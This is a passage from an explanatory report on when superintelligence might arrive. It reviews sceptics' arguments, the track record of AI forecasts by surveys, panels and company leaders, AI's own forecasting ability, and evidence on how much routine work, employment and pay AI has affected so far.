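Narayanan and Kapoor also think that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is incoherent. They argue that nobody can place humans, animals and machines on a single scale of intelligence, and that human abilities come mostly from knowledge and tools. A visitor from the ancient past would find modern people superintelligent, although our brains are much the same. They see AI as another tool, so when it improves, people who use it improve as well. They therefore think the fair comparison is between AI working alone and people working with AI.

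Some goals are also out of reach for any intelligence. Nobody will predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until they make the forecast useless. Narayanan thinks that a surprising number of tasks have limits like this and that people are already close to them.

The definition of superintelligence used here can withstand the first objection because it compares AI with the best humans one task at a time, so it doesn't need a single scale. The objection about tools is harder to answer, because the test for a superhuman AI researcher compares AI with people working without AI. A system could pass even if people and AI together would do better. In chess, people working with AI no longer do better than AI alone, but Narayanan and Kapoor predict that few real-world tasks will be like chess.

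"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Clear and repeated wins for AI in either area would be strong evidence against the paper's view. Few other sceptics have made predictions that are as easy to check.

In July, Narayanan made a related claim, that language models seemed nowhere close to the flashes of insight behind great scientific discoveries, with a few possible exceptions in narrow domains. That is hard to maintain for mathematics after the autumn's proofs, and in his September note he had already set such limits aside because AI might soon overcome them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is still compatible with his broader view, since a mathematician and an AI found it together.

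### Who benefits from the prediction?

Other critics focus more on who gains from talk of superintelligence than on whether it is possible. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay from December 2025, James O'Sullivan argues that the loudest warnings come from the people building the technology. He says that describing it as both inevitable and dangerous makes them look indispensable, justifies enormous valuations and helps them avoid democratic control. Meanwhile, he argues, governments pay less attention to harms that AI already causes, such as software that tracks warehouse workers' every movement. He adds that since the mid-twentieth century, experts have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades, a timeline that attracts investment while postponing accountability.

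In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) is similarly suspicious of METR's report, citing its redactions and Anthropic's plan to go public later that month at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion.

A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false. Good and Vinge predicted superintelligence long before companies sold chatbots, and some of the forecasters with the earliest dates want a slowdown that would cost AI companies money. The computer-checked proofs in mathematics don't depend on trust either. But the criticism is a good reason to discount claims that only the company can verify, which include much of the evidence on AI research. Outside researchers with full access, nothing to gain and the right to publish everything could answer the criticism by confirming what the companies report. If they found much less than the companies had reported, O'Sullivan's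 suspicions would look justified.

O'Sullivan's political argument gives no date for superintelligence. His main point is that people choose what to build, so superintelligence might never come because societies decide against it. He writes that his proposals, which include citizens' assemblies and public ownership of computing power, do not depend on whether AGI arrives. Anthropic, one of the companies he criticises, accepts part of this. Its *When AI builds itself* says that full recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable", but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

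### Direction, speed and scale

Williams tries to identify what the two camps still disagree about by dividing the case for imminent superintelligence into three claims: AI will automate AI research within a few years, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. Each claim predicts the direction, speed and scale of change. Williams leans towards the sceptics, partly because the largest and fastest transformation in history is unlikely to happen in any given few years. But he thinks their strongest arguments show at most that the change will be slower, more uneven or less extreme, not that AI is heading in a different direction.

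This describes Naam well. It mostly describes Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They decline to predict what comes after the period they describe, because it may be as hard to foresee as computers were at the start of the Industrial Revolution. It describes O'Sullivan less well, because he thinks the direction is a political choice.

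The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, wrote in his introduction to it that the AI of 2040 will "look godlike" whether or not there is an intelligence explosion. In November, Smith (2026) added in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that he was increasingly sceptical that the debate about AI safety should centre on one. If he is right about 2040, governments would have less than fifteen years to prepare, even if the sceptics are right about an explosion.

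## How accurate have AI forecasts been so far?

Most people who made checkable predictions about AI in the past few years expected it to improve more slowly than it did. *AI 2027* and the heads of AI companies usually predicted advances somewhat earlier than they happened. Nobody has a track record of predicting superintelligence, and people who predict benchmark scores equally well can disagree by decades about when it will arrive.

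### Who underestimated AI?

The broadest comparison is *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. Todd looked back over 18 months of predictions by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd thinks that anyone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

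His own forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was far too low. When he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in August 2025, he was more bullish than most of its members, but he still expected AI to score only 32% by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters also underestimated how fast OpenAI and Anthropic would grow. They expected the two companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July.

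Todd says he made two mistakes in his early forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and because he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, he often chose a number between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points. When a score grows by a steady proportion, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecast that adds two points each time will end up far too low.

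He and most other forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on GDP or employment by now. The forecasts that proved too low were mainly about what AI can do and how much customers would pay for it.

Forecasters in an older tournament also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores predictions that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022. On four tests of AI, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered only 2.3% likely. The forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology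 in general.

Earlier forecasts showed no such bias. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on AI Impacts' 2016 survey, noted that many of its milestones were expected within a decade and so would test the experts' reliability. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, by 2023 the 352 researchers surveyed had turned out to be too early on six milestones and too late on six. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. AI had not yet beaten people at the video game Angry Birds, though the researchers had been almost sure it would.

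### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most forecasts because it describes events almost month by month. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reviewed the story's first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 100% means that progress was as fast as in the story and 50% means that it was half as fast. The average by category was about 65%. The average over individual predictions was 75%, but they think that is a worse measure. By July, newer data had raised their overall estimate to about 75%, and Todd cites a later range of 70% to 90%.

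The story overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software problems. It predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Its accuracy on time horizons depends on the curve used for comparison, because the project's original graph contained an error. Actual progress kept pace with the corrected curve but was only two-thirds as fast as the original graph showed.

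In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the story's pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, the same arithmetic gives about August 2027 to the end of 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their range for the 65% pace to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

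A pace below 1 is roughly what they should have expected, since the story followed Kokotajlo's most likely year rather than his median, which was later. The two also graded their own work, though they published a spreadsheet of every numerical prediction and its result.

The grades cover the part of the story that was easiest to predict, because its predictions for 2025 mostly continued existing trends and AI takes over research only later. In February, AI was speeding up research less than the story had predicted, but by the project's November estimate it was five months ahead of the story.

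### A survey that got the benchmarks right

One group predicted AI benchmark results well. At the turn of 2025, 421 people predicted, in an AI Digest survey, where AI would be at the end of that year. AI Digest had recruited them mainly through posts on X and its monthly newsletter. Epoch AI scored their answers.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
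| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was close partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were well below the final result and those made after it were slightly above, so the errors partly cancelled out.

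Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified contained it, but only 58% of those for revenue did. Even though this group expected human-level machines early, it predicted only half of the actual revenue. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold.

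### What the expert panel expected

AI has already exceeded some of the longer-range forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. In 2025 the panel's median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, and only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more. AI passed both scores more than three years early.

The panel also expected AI's 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and it had already reached 3.1 hours by May. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. If the horizon kept doubling every four months after May, it passed eight hours around the end of October 2026.

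Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. In September 2026 OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Between August and September 2025, 277 experts had estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives their median answers as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd reports that researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey were further off, with a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of this kind.

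The expert panel's 10% forecast was probably too high for the question as written, though it may look much too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication, so an answer published in September 2026 can't qualify by the end of 2027. Mayland gave 2027 only a 2% chance for this reason.

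The 2040 forecast is a fairer test, because the waiting period hardly matters over 15 years. The median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would at least help to solve one of the problems in that time, and AI did so in about a year. One event can't show that 60% was wrong, but the panelists' reasons are more revealing. Many of those with low forecasts argued that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years, or that language models could not produce the deep new ideas required. Those with high forecasts often cited a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Mayland says his own forecast depended most on how seriously to take Hassabis.

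### What company leaders predicted

In January 2025 Hassabis said that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. The table compares this prediction, and others that have come due, with what happened.

| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years | Wrong |
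| Musk, March 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than "any single human next year" | Wrong |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | In 2025, AI agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | Partly right; coding agents caught on, but personal assistants struggled |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | A Millennium Prize Problem within 18 months | Two months late, and OpenAI solved it |
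| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months and "essentially all" of it in twelve | Late; true of many software teams by September 2026 |
| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 will "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | Right, at least in mathematics |

Amodei's prediction is hard to grade because he didn't say clearly whose code he meant. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that Anthropic merged over 30,000 code changes a day in September, up from about 2,500 in May. That shows how much code AI can produce at one company, but not what share of the world's code AI writes.

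Most of the leaders' broader predictions can't be judged yet. In October 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI, which he described as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, "could come as early as 2026", though it might take much longer. That prediction is hard to prove wrong. In January 2026 he thought powerful AI might be as little as one to two years away. The same month, Musk said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026 and would be "no later than next year". In February Altman said that "early versions of true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away.

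Hassabis used to be the most cautious of the four, but his dates have moved fastest. In 2025 he expected AGI, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, in five to ten years. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report from 澎湃新闻, tracks his later estimates. In April 2026 he thought AGI was very likely within five years, in June he said three to five years, and in October he said two to three. The far end of his range has moved from 2035 to 2029. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* quotes him in its headline.

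All four men run companies that need investors to believe in AI, which gives them a reason to name early dates. They also see models and results before anyone else. Panelists who dismissed Hassabis's remark as corporate talk did worse than those who believed it. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that followed, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy". Each person's record on each kind of claim is a better guide. The leaders have been fairly good at predicting particular abilities about a year ahead. On AI that surpasses people at everything, the only predictions in the table whose dates have passed are Musk's, and both were wrong.

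### Why a good record may not carry over

Two forecasters can agree about every benchmark and still disagree about when superintelligence will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median forecast for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree mainly about how well benchmark scores measure real progress towards AGI. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 got similar forecasting scores to those who expected them later. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions had almost no relation to their long-run views about threats to humanity.

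AI has recently been reaching benchmark levels earlier than forecast, so anyone who expects superintelligence once AI reaches a certain level on a benchmark should now expect it sooner. But someone like Erdil, who doubts that benchmarks measure the right thing, has less reason to change his date.

Forecasters also have no earlier superintelligence to learn from. When Mayland forecast the spread of driverless taxis, he could look up how many trips they already made and how quickly other technologies had spread. For superintelligence, the closest thing to a record is old predictions, some of which were far too early. I. J. Good, for example, expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Recent forecasters have underestimated short-term progress, but that doesn't mean forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive are also too late.

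The forecasts will be hard to score even after their dates pass. Many would have no result if AI development were deliberately slowed, and the event they predict is vaguely defined. Readers could easily misjudge the outcome of even the Millennium question, which had a named institute and written rules to settle it. The 2022 tournament instead asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, so forecasters had to predict a philosopher's opinion as well as the technology. Superforecasters put the chance that he would at 1%, and experts put it at 9%.

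### Can AI forecast its own progress?

AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election or how many cars a company will deliver. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters.

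The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for that comparison in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems were compared with a single past set of human forecasts. Good Judgment certifies superforecasters, so it has an interest here too, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness. Dominus (2026) adds in *The copier line* that some of the test's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, none clearly beat that price, so a system could score well on those questions by copying it.

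Metaculus avoids the first problem by comparing AI systems with ten professional forecasters who answer the same questions at the same time. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the AI systems did worse. Metaculus reports that the team of AI systems scored −20 in mid-2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the latest contest, a gap too small to show that the professionals were better forecasters. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

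A tie is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the next two years should show whether that prediction is right. It would fail if AI forecasters kept improving instead of leveling off near the best humans.

Many forecasts of superintelligence are conditional. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on "if" questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the institute is now studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real election or AI policy.

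Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, though some experts doubt that forecasters are especially weak on this subject. In the summer of 2026, the forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

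## How much routine work does AI do now?

AI writes most of the code at some leading software companies, and it helps with a growing share of other office work. People still do most routine work across the economy. AI can do more in tests than firms let it do in practice. Its most likely effect on jobs so far is that companies are hiring fewer young people.

Figures about AI at work are easy to misread because they measure different things. An AI can pass a test of a job that no firm has given it, and a firm that uses AI every day can still use it for only a small part of its work. A fall in employment can be due to AI or to other causes, such as higher interest rates.

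### Tests of paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that freelancers have already been paid to complete, such as building plans, animations, data analysis and web apps. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed it with the data company Scale AI. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare the AI's work with a professional's and judge whether a paying client would accept it. Many of the projects take skill, but a client could describe each one in advance and check the result.

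When Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard. About eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* lists a top score of 15.8%, a difference of about one project out of 240. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then.

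The scoring is strict, so an animation that needs another hour of human work counts as a failure. The 16% therefore roughly indicates the share of projects a client could give to AI instead of a freelancer. AI could do part of the work on many of the others.

AI does better on GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks, which are usually smaller. By 2025, AI matched or beat professionals on nearly half of them. But Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such tests would not show that AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Employees also have to find out what needs doing, which may be one reason the models Hong tested fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff.

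### Use and adoption

In a survey of Claude users that Anthropic (2026) began in April, about half of some 9,700 respondents said AI could already handle at least half of their work tasks, according to Enterprise DNA. About 35% expected it to handle most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. The respondents had chosen to use Claude, so they are not typical workers. They also may not have given Claude all the tasks they think it could do.

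In September 2025, Anthropic examined work that companies' own software was sending to Claude. It classed 77% of this work as automation, in which Claude does the whole task, compared with about half of use on the Claude website. In most of the rest, people worked through a task with Claude step by step.

These are shares of AI use, which can be very different from shares of work. If a firm processes 1,000 invoices a month and gives Claude ten of them to handle from start to finish, all its AI use is automation, but AI does 1% of the work.

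*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 AI models from different companies. More than half of the text the models processed through OpenRouter was for agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves. Agents process much more text per task than chatbots do, so their share of tasks was probably smaller. OpenRouter also handles only about 2% of the world's AI use.

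The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI in any business function. In the latest results, 25.0% of establishments (individual workplaces) said they do, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Adoption is above 60% in computing and publishing. The overall figure is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier.

Surveys of workers give higher figures, approaching 50% in the United States. The two results are compatible because a small shop and a large office each count as one establishment, and large workplaces are more likely to use AI. Employees may also use a chatbot their employer hasn't officially adopted. Neither kind of survey measures how much work AI does. A bakery where someone once asked a chatbot to improve an advertisement could count as a user, and so could a company that uses AI for all its accounting.

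### Software

AI has taken over more of the work in software than in any other large field, and Anthropic is an extreme example. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August, Claude agents were logging six hours in interactive sessions for every hour that employees worked.

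That ratio exaggerates how much the agents do. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that they spend more time waiting for people than working. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions happen because an agent needs a person's input.

The engineers' work has shifted towards telling agents what to build, reviewing the results and keeping track of them as they work. Reading is now a large part of the job. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, so staff build tools to follow the agents without reading it all. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work". The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago.

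Junior positions now make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hires, and hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical knowledge. The company produces more code per person and closes more sales per salesperson than before. Wilmers and colleagues also followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This makes it unlikely that the gains came only from hiring better people, though some employees may have adopted the tools because they had more work to do.

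Anthropic has more reasons than most companies to use Claude, which it makes, but coding agents are spreading elsewhere too. Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that people who use its Claude Code agent spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. But the GitHub study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that more code does not lead to an equal increase in finished software.

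### Call centres, clerical work and physical work

Call centre work is a natural candidate for automation because many customers ask the same questions, and the answers are often in a manual. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), the workforce data firm Revelio Labs found that call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the people who left found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

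The timing suggests that AI played a part, but the decline could also have other causes, such as customers moving to apps and websites. Employment hasn't fallen everywhere. In the Philippines, firms that run call centres and other office services for foreign clients added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry association quoted in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). A 5% fall over nearly three years also leaves most of the jobs in place. AI may be answering more questions than the job losses suggest, if customers now ask more questions overall or staff spend longer on the difficult ones.

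There is more evidence about how much clerical work AI can do than about how much it does. In January 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude could do a large part of the work of data entry keyers, who type information into computer systems. The estimate took into account how often Claude succeeded at tasks and how important each task was to the job. Companies whose software sends work to Claude use it more for office and administrative tasks than people on the Claude website do. Neither finding shows what share of the world's forms and invoices AI now processes.

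AI has changed physical work much less. Factories have for decades used machines for repetitive tasks such as welding car bodies, and driverless taxis carry passengers in some American cities. But most robots that could work in an unfamiliar building are still in trials. So far AI has increased the demand for some manual workers. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction linked to data centres has added 319,000 more jobs since 2022 than it would have if it had followed the wider construction trend. Much of that work will end when the buildings are finished.

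### Jobs and pay

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that American companies announced and attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people US employers usually lay off or dismiss each month. The count leaves out vacancies that companies never advertise and workers who leave and aren't replaced.

The count also depends on companies giving the real reason, and some may prefer to blame AI instead of weak sales. A separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which also relies on the reasons companies give, reached a record 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May, then fell to 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable between those months, so these figures are a poor guide to how much work it is replacing.

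Lichtenberg reports that Goldman used its own model to estimate the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. Its economists also found that industries with higher AI adoption tend to have weaker job growth and higher unemployment. These findings add evidence beyond companies' own explanations for job cuts, but many technology firms that adopted AI early had also hired heavily during the pandemic and might have cut jobs anyway.

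*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a larger estimate from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. The two organisations calculate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. There are about 31.9 million such jobs, so the shortfall is roughly 4.5% of the expected total. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall to employers hiring fewer people, rather than to layoffs.

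The 1.5 million gap reflects all causes, and the researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes besides AI. The estimate also assumes that the old trend would have continued for years. The same report has better evidence about entry-level jobs, because it compares industries. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use a lot of AI was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the wider economy hardly changed. RAISE US's partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

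The most detailed evidence about young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of payroll records from the company ADP. It follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at the same firms and divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups where a model could do the most, and grew by about 10% in the other three.

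For every 100 young workers at the start, there were 89 in the exposed occupations and 110 in the others by the end. The researchers report a 19% gap because 89 is 19% less than 110. The exposed occupations lost 11% of their young workers, and almost half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed ones. The gap was 15% a year earlier. It comes mainly from reduced hiring, and the researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

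Several details suggest AI is part of the cause. The gap kept widening after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment has been flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Interest rates and remote work don't easily explain that difference, or why young workers are affected so much more than their older colleagues.

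The researchers still don't claim to have measured AI's effect. The gap shrinks when they account for differences in education between occupations, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Some of the trends also began before ChatGPT. In their summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), they add that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on the choice of method. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but it could be responsible for much less than the full 19%.

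Other studies suggest that AI affects hiring. TechInformed reports that a March 2026 paper by economists at Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, but tentative signs of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25. Tsyvinski compared firms by how closely their share prices moved with the use of AI agents. A firm one standard deviation more exposed by this measure had 2.1% lower growth in job postings over the next six months, mostly in non-senior jobs. General AI use had no such link once he controlled for the use of agents, which fits the idea that handing over whole tasks affects hiring more than using a chatbot does. But share prices also reflect what investors expect, and the more exposed firms may have had other reasons to hire less.

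Managers can explain why they are hiring fewer people, which payroll data can't show. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. According to a Chinese article about the study, Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, nine had cut outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services, and only two had eliminated jobs and laid people off. The outsourcing cuts would not appear among these companies' own layoffs, because the jobs are lost at their suppliers. The interviews covered only Claude's customers, so they can't show how common these changes are among companies generally.

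The evidence on pay is less consistent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found changes mainly in employment, with little effect so far on base pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations but no detectable effect on employment. The study used averages for whole occupations, which could easily hide a fall in employment among workers in their early twenties.

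The wage result is harder to attribute to AI. The effect was largest among low-paid and service workers and insignificant among top earners, although people use Claude more for work that requires education. Low earners' pay grew unusually fast after the pandemic, and the end of that fast growth could explain part of the result.

AI-related freelance projects tend to be larger than other projects, but they pay only slightly more per hour. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that their fixed budgets were about 52% higher than those of similar postings from the same month, while their hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Clients may choose AI for their bigger projects,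 so this doesn't show that AI made any project bigger.

### Why firms hand over less than they could

AI may save little time for someone who has to check its work. Suppose a clerk takes ten minutes to answer a supplier's query, and AI can draft an answer in seconds but gets one in ten wrong. If the clerk spends four minutes checking each draft and redoes the wrong ones, the average query takes five minutes, half as long as before. If checking takes nine minutes, AI saves no time. Any mistakes the clerk misses reduce the benefit further.

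Checking AI's work is also hardest on the tasks where it makes the most mistakes. An Anthropic economist quoted in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) said Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks, so the value of the result depends on how well the user can judge it.

Sometimes AI saves one person time but leaves someone else to check the work. The staff Anthropic interviewed described "Claude grenades", long AI-written documents that heavy users send to their colleagues. Writing one may take a few seconds, while the recipient spends more than ten minutes working out what it means. The sender appears more productive, but the firm as a whole may be slower.

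Liability is another reason to keep people involved. If a contract contains a mistake, the client will hold the law firm responsible, so a lawyer has to read what AI drafted. One law firm in the interviews now has junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together, partly so that the juniors still learn how to judge that work.

AI also has to fit into a firm's existing systems, and somebody has to maintain what it builds. The operations director of a large law firm planned to use AI to build a tool for tracking recruitment, but dropped the plan after working out the cost. According to City AM's *Anthropic: AI hasn’t caused job losses yet, but hiring is slowing*, Anthropic expects AI's use to lag behind its abilities, perhaps for years, because of legal constraints, technical integration and the need for human oversight.

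Some tasks require knowledge that has never been written down. At one company in the interviews, the chief investment officer discovered that an AI-generated financial forecast relied on outdated assumptions. An employee might have known they were outdated without reading it in any document. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young people has fallen in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while employment of experienced workers has grown in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice.

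Employees don't always want their managers to know how much AI can do. Among the AI uses with a clear benefit in Anthropic's interviews, 55% raised the company's output and only 7% directly benefited employees, Huxiu reports. One executive found that staff were hiding the ten hours a week AI saved them because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. If this is common, people are handing over more work to AI than their employers realise.

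### Which routine work has AI taken over?

Nobody has measured what share of all routine work AI does. The table is a rough estimate from the evidence above, which comes mostly from the United States.

| AI's share | Routine work | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Most | Writing and testing code at leading AI companies and in software teams that rely on agents | Decide what to build, review it and take responsibility |
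| Part | Coding elsewhere; answering customers' standard questions; data entry and invoices; first drafts of contracts, reports and marketing material | Check the results, handle unusual cases and do the work at firms that don't use AI |
| Hardly any | Cleaning, repairs, building, personal care and most driving | Nearly all of it |

AI therefore now does most routine work in part of the software industry, but not in the wider economy. The middle row could change fastest, because existing AI can do much of that work. Goldman's economists don't expect AI to have a larger effect on employment until after 2027, according to Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*.

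## Why prepare for superintelligence before it arrives?

The main reason to prepare early is that some preparations take years and others may become impossible once superintelligence exists. While AI is mostly a tool for ordinary tasks, people can still decide how to handle superintelligence. The case for early preparation is strong for measures that are cheap or would be useful even without superintelligence, and weaker for expensive ones.

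### The argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. There is a real chance that superintelligence will arrive soon.
2. Its effects, good or bad, would be very large.
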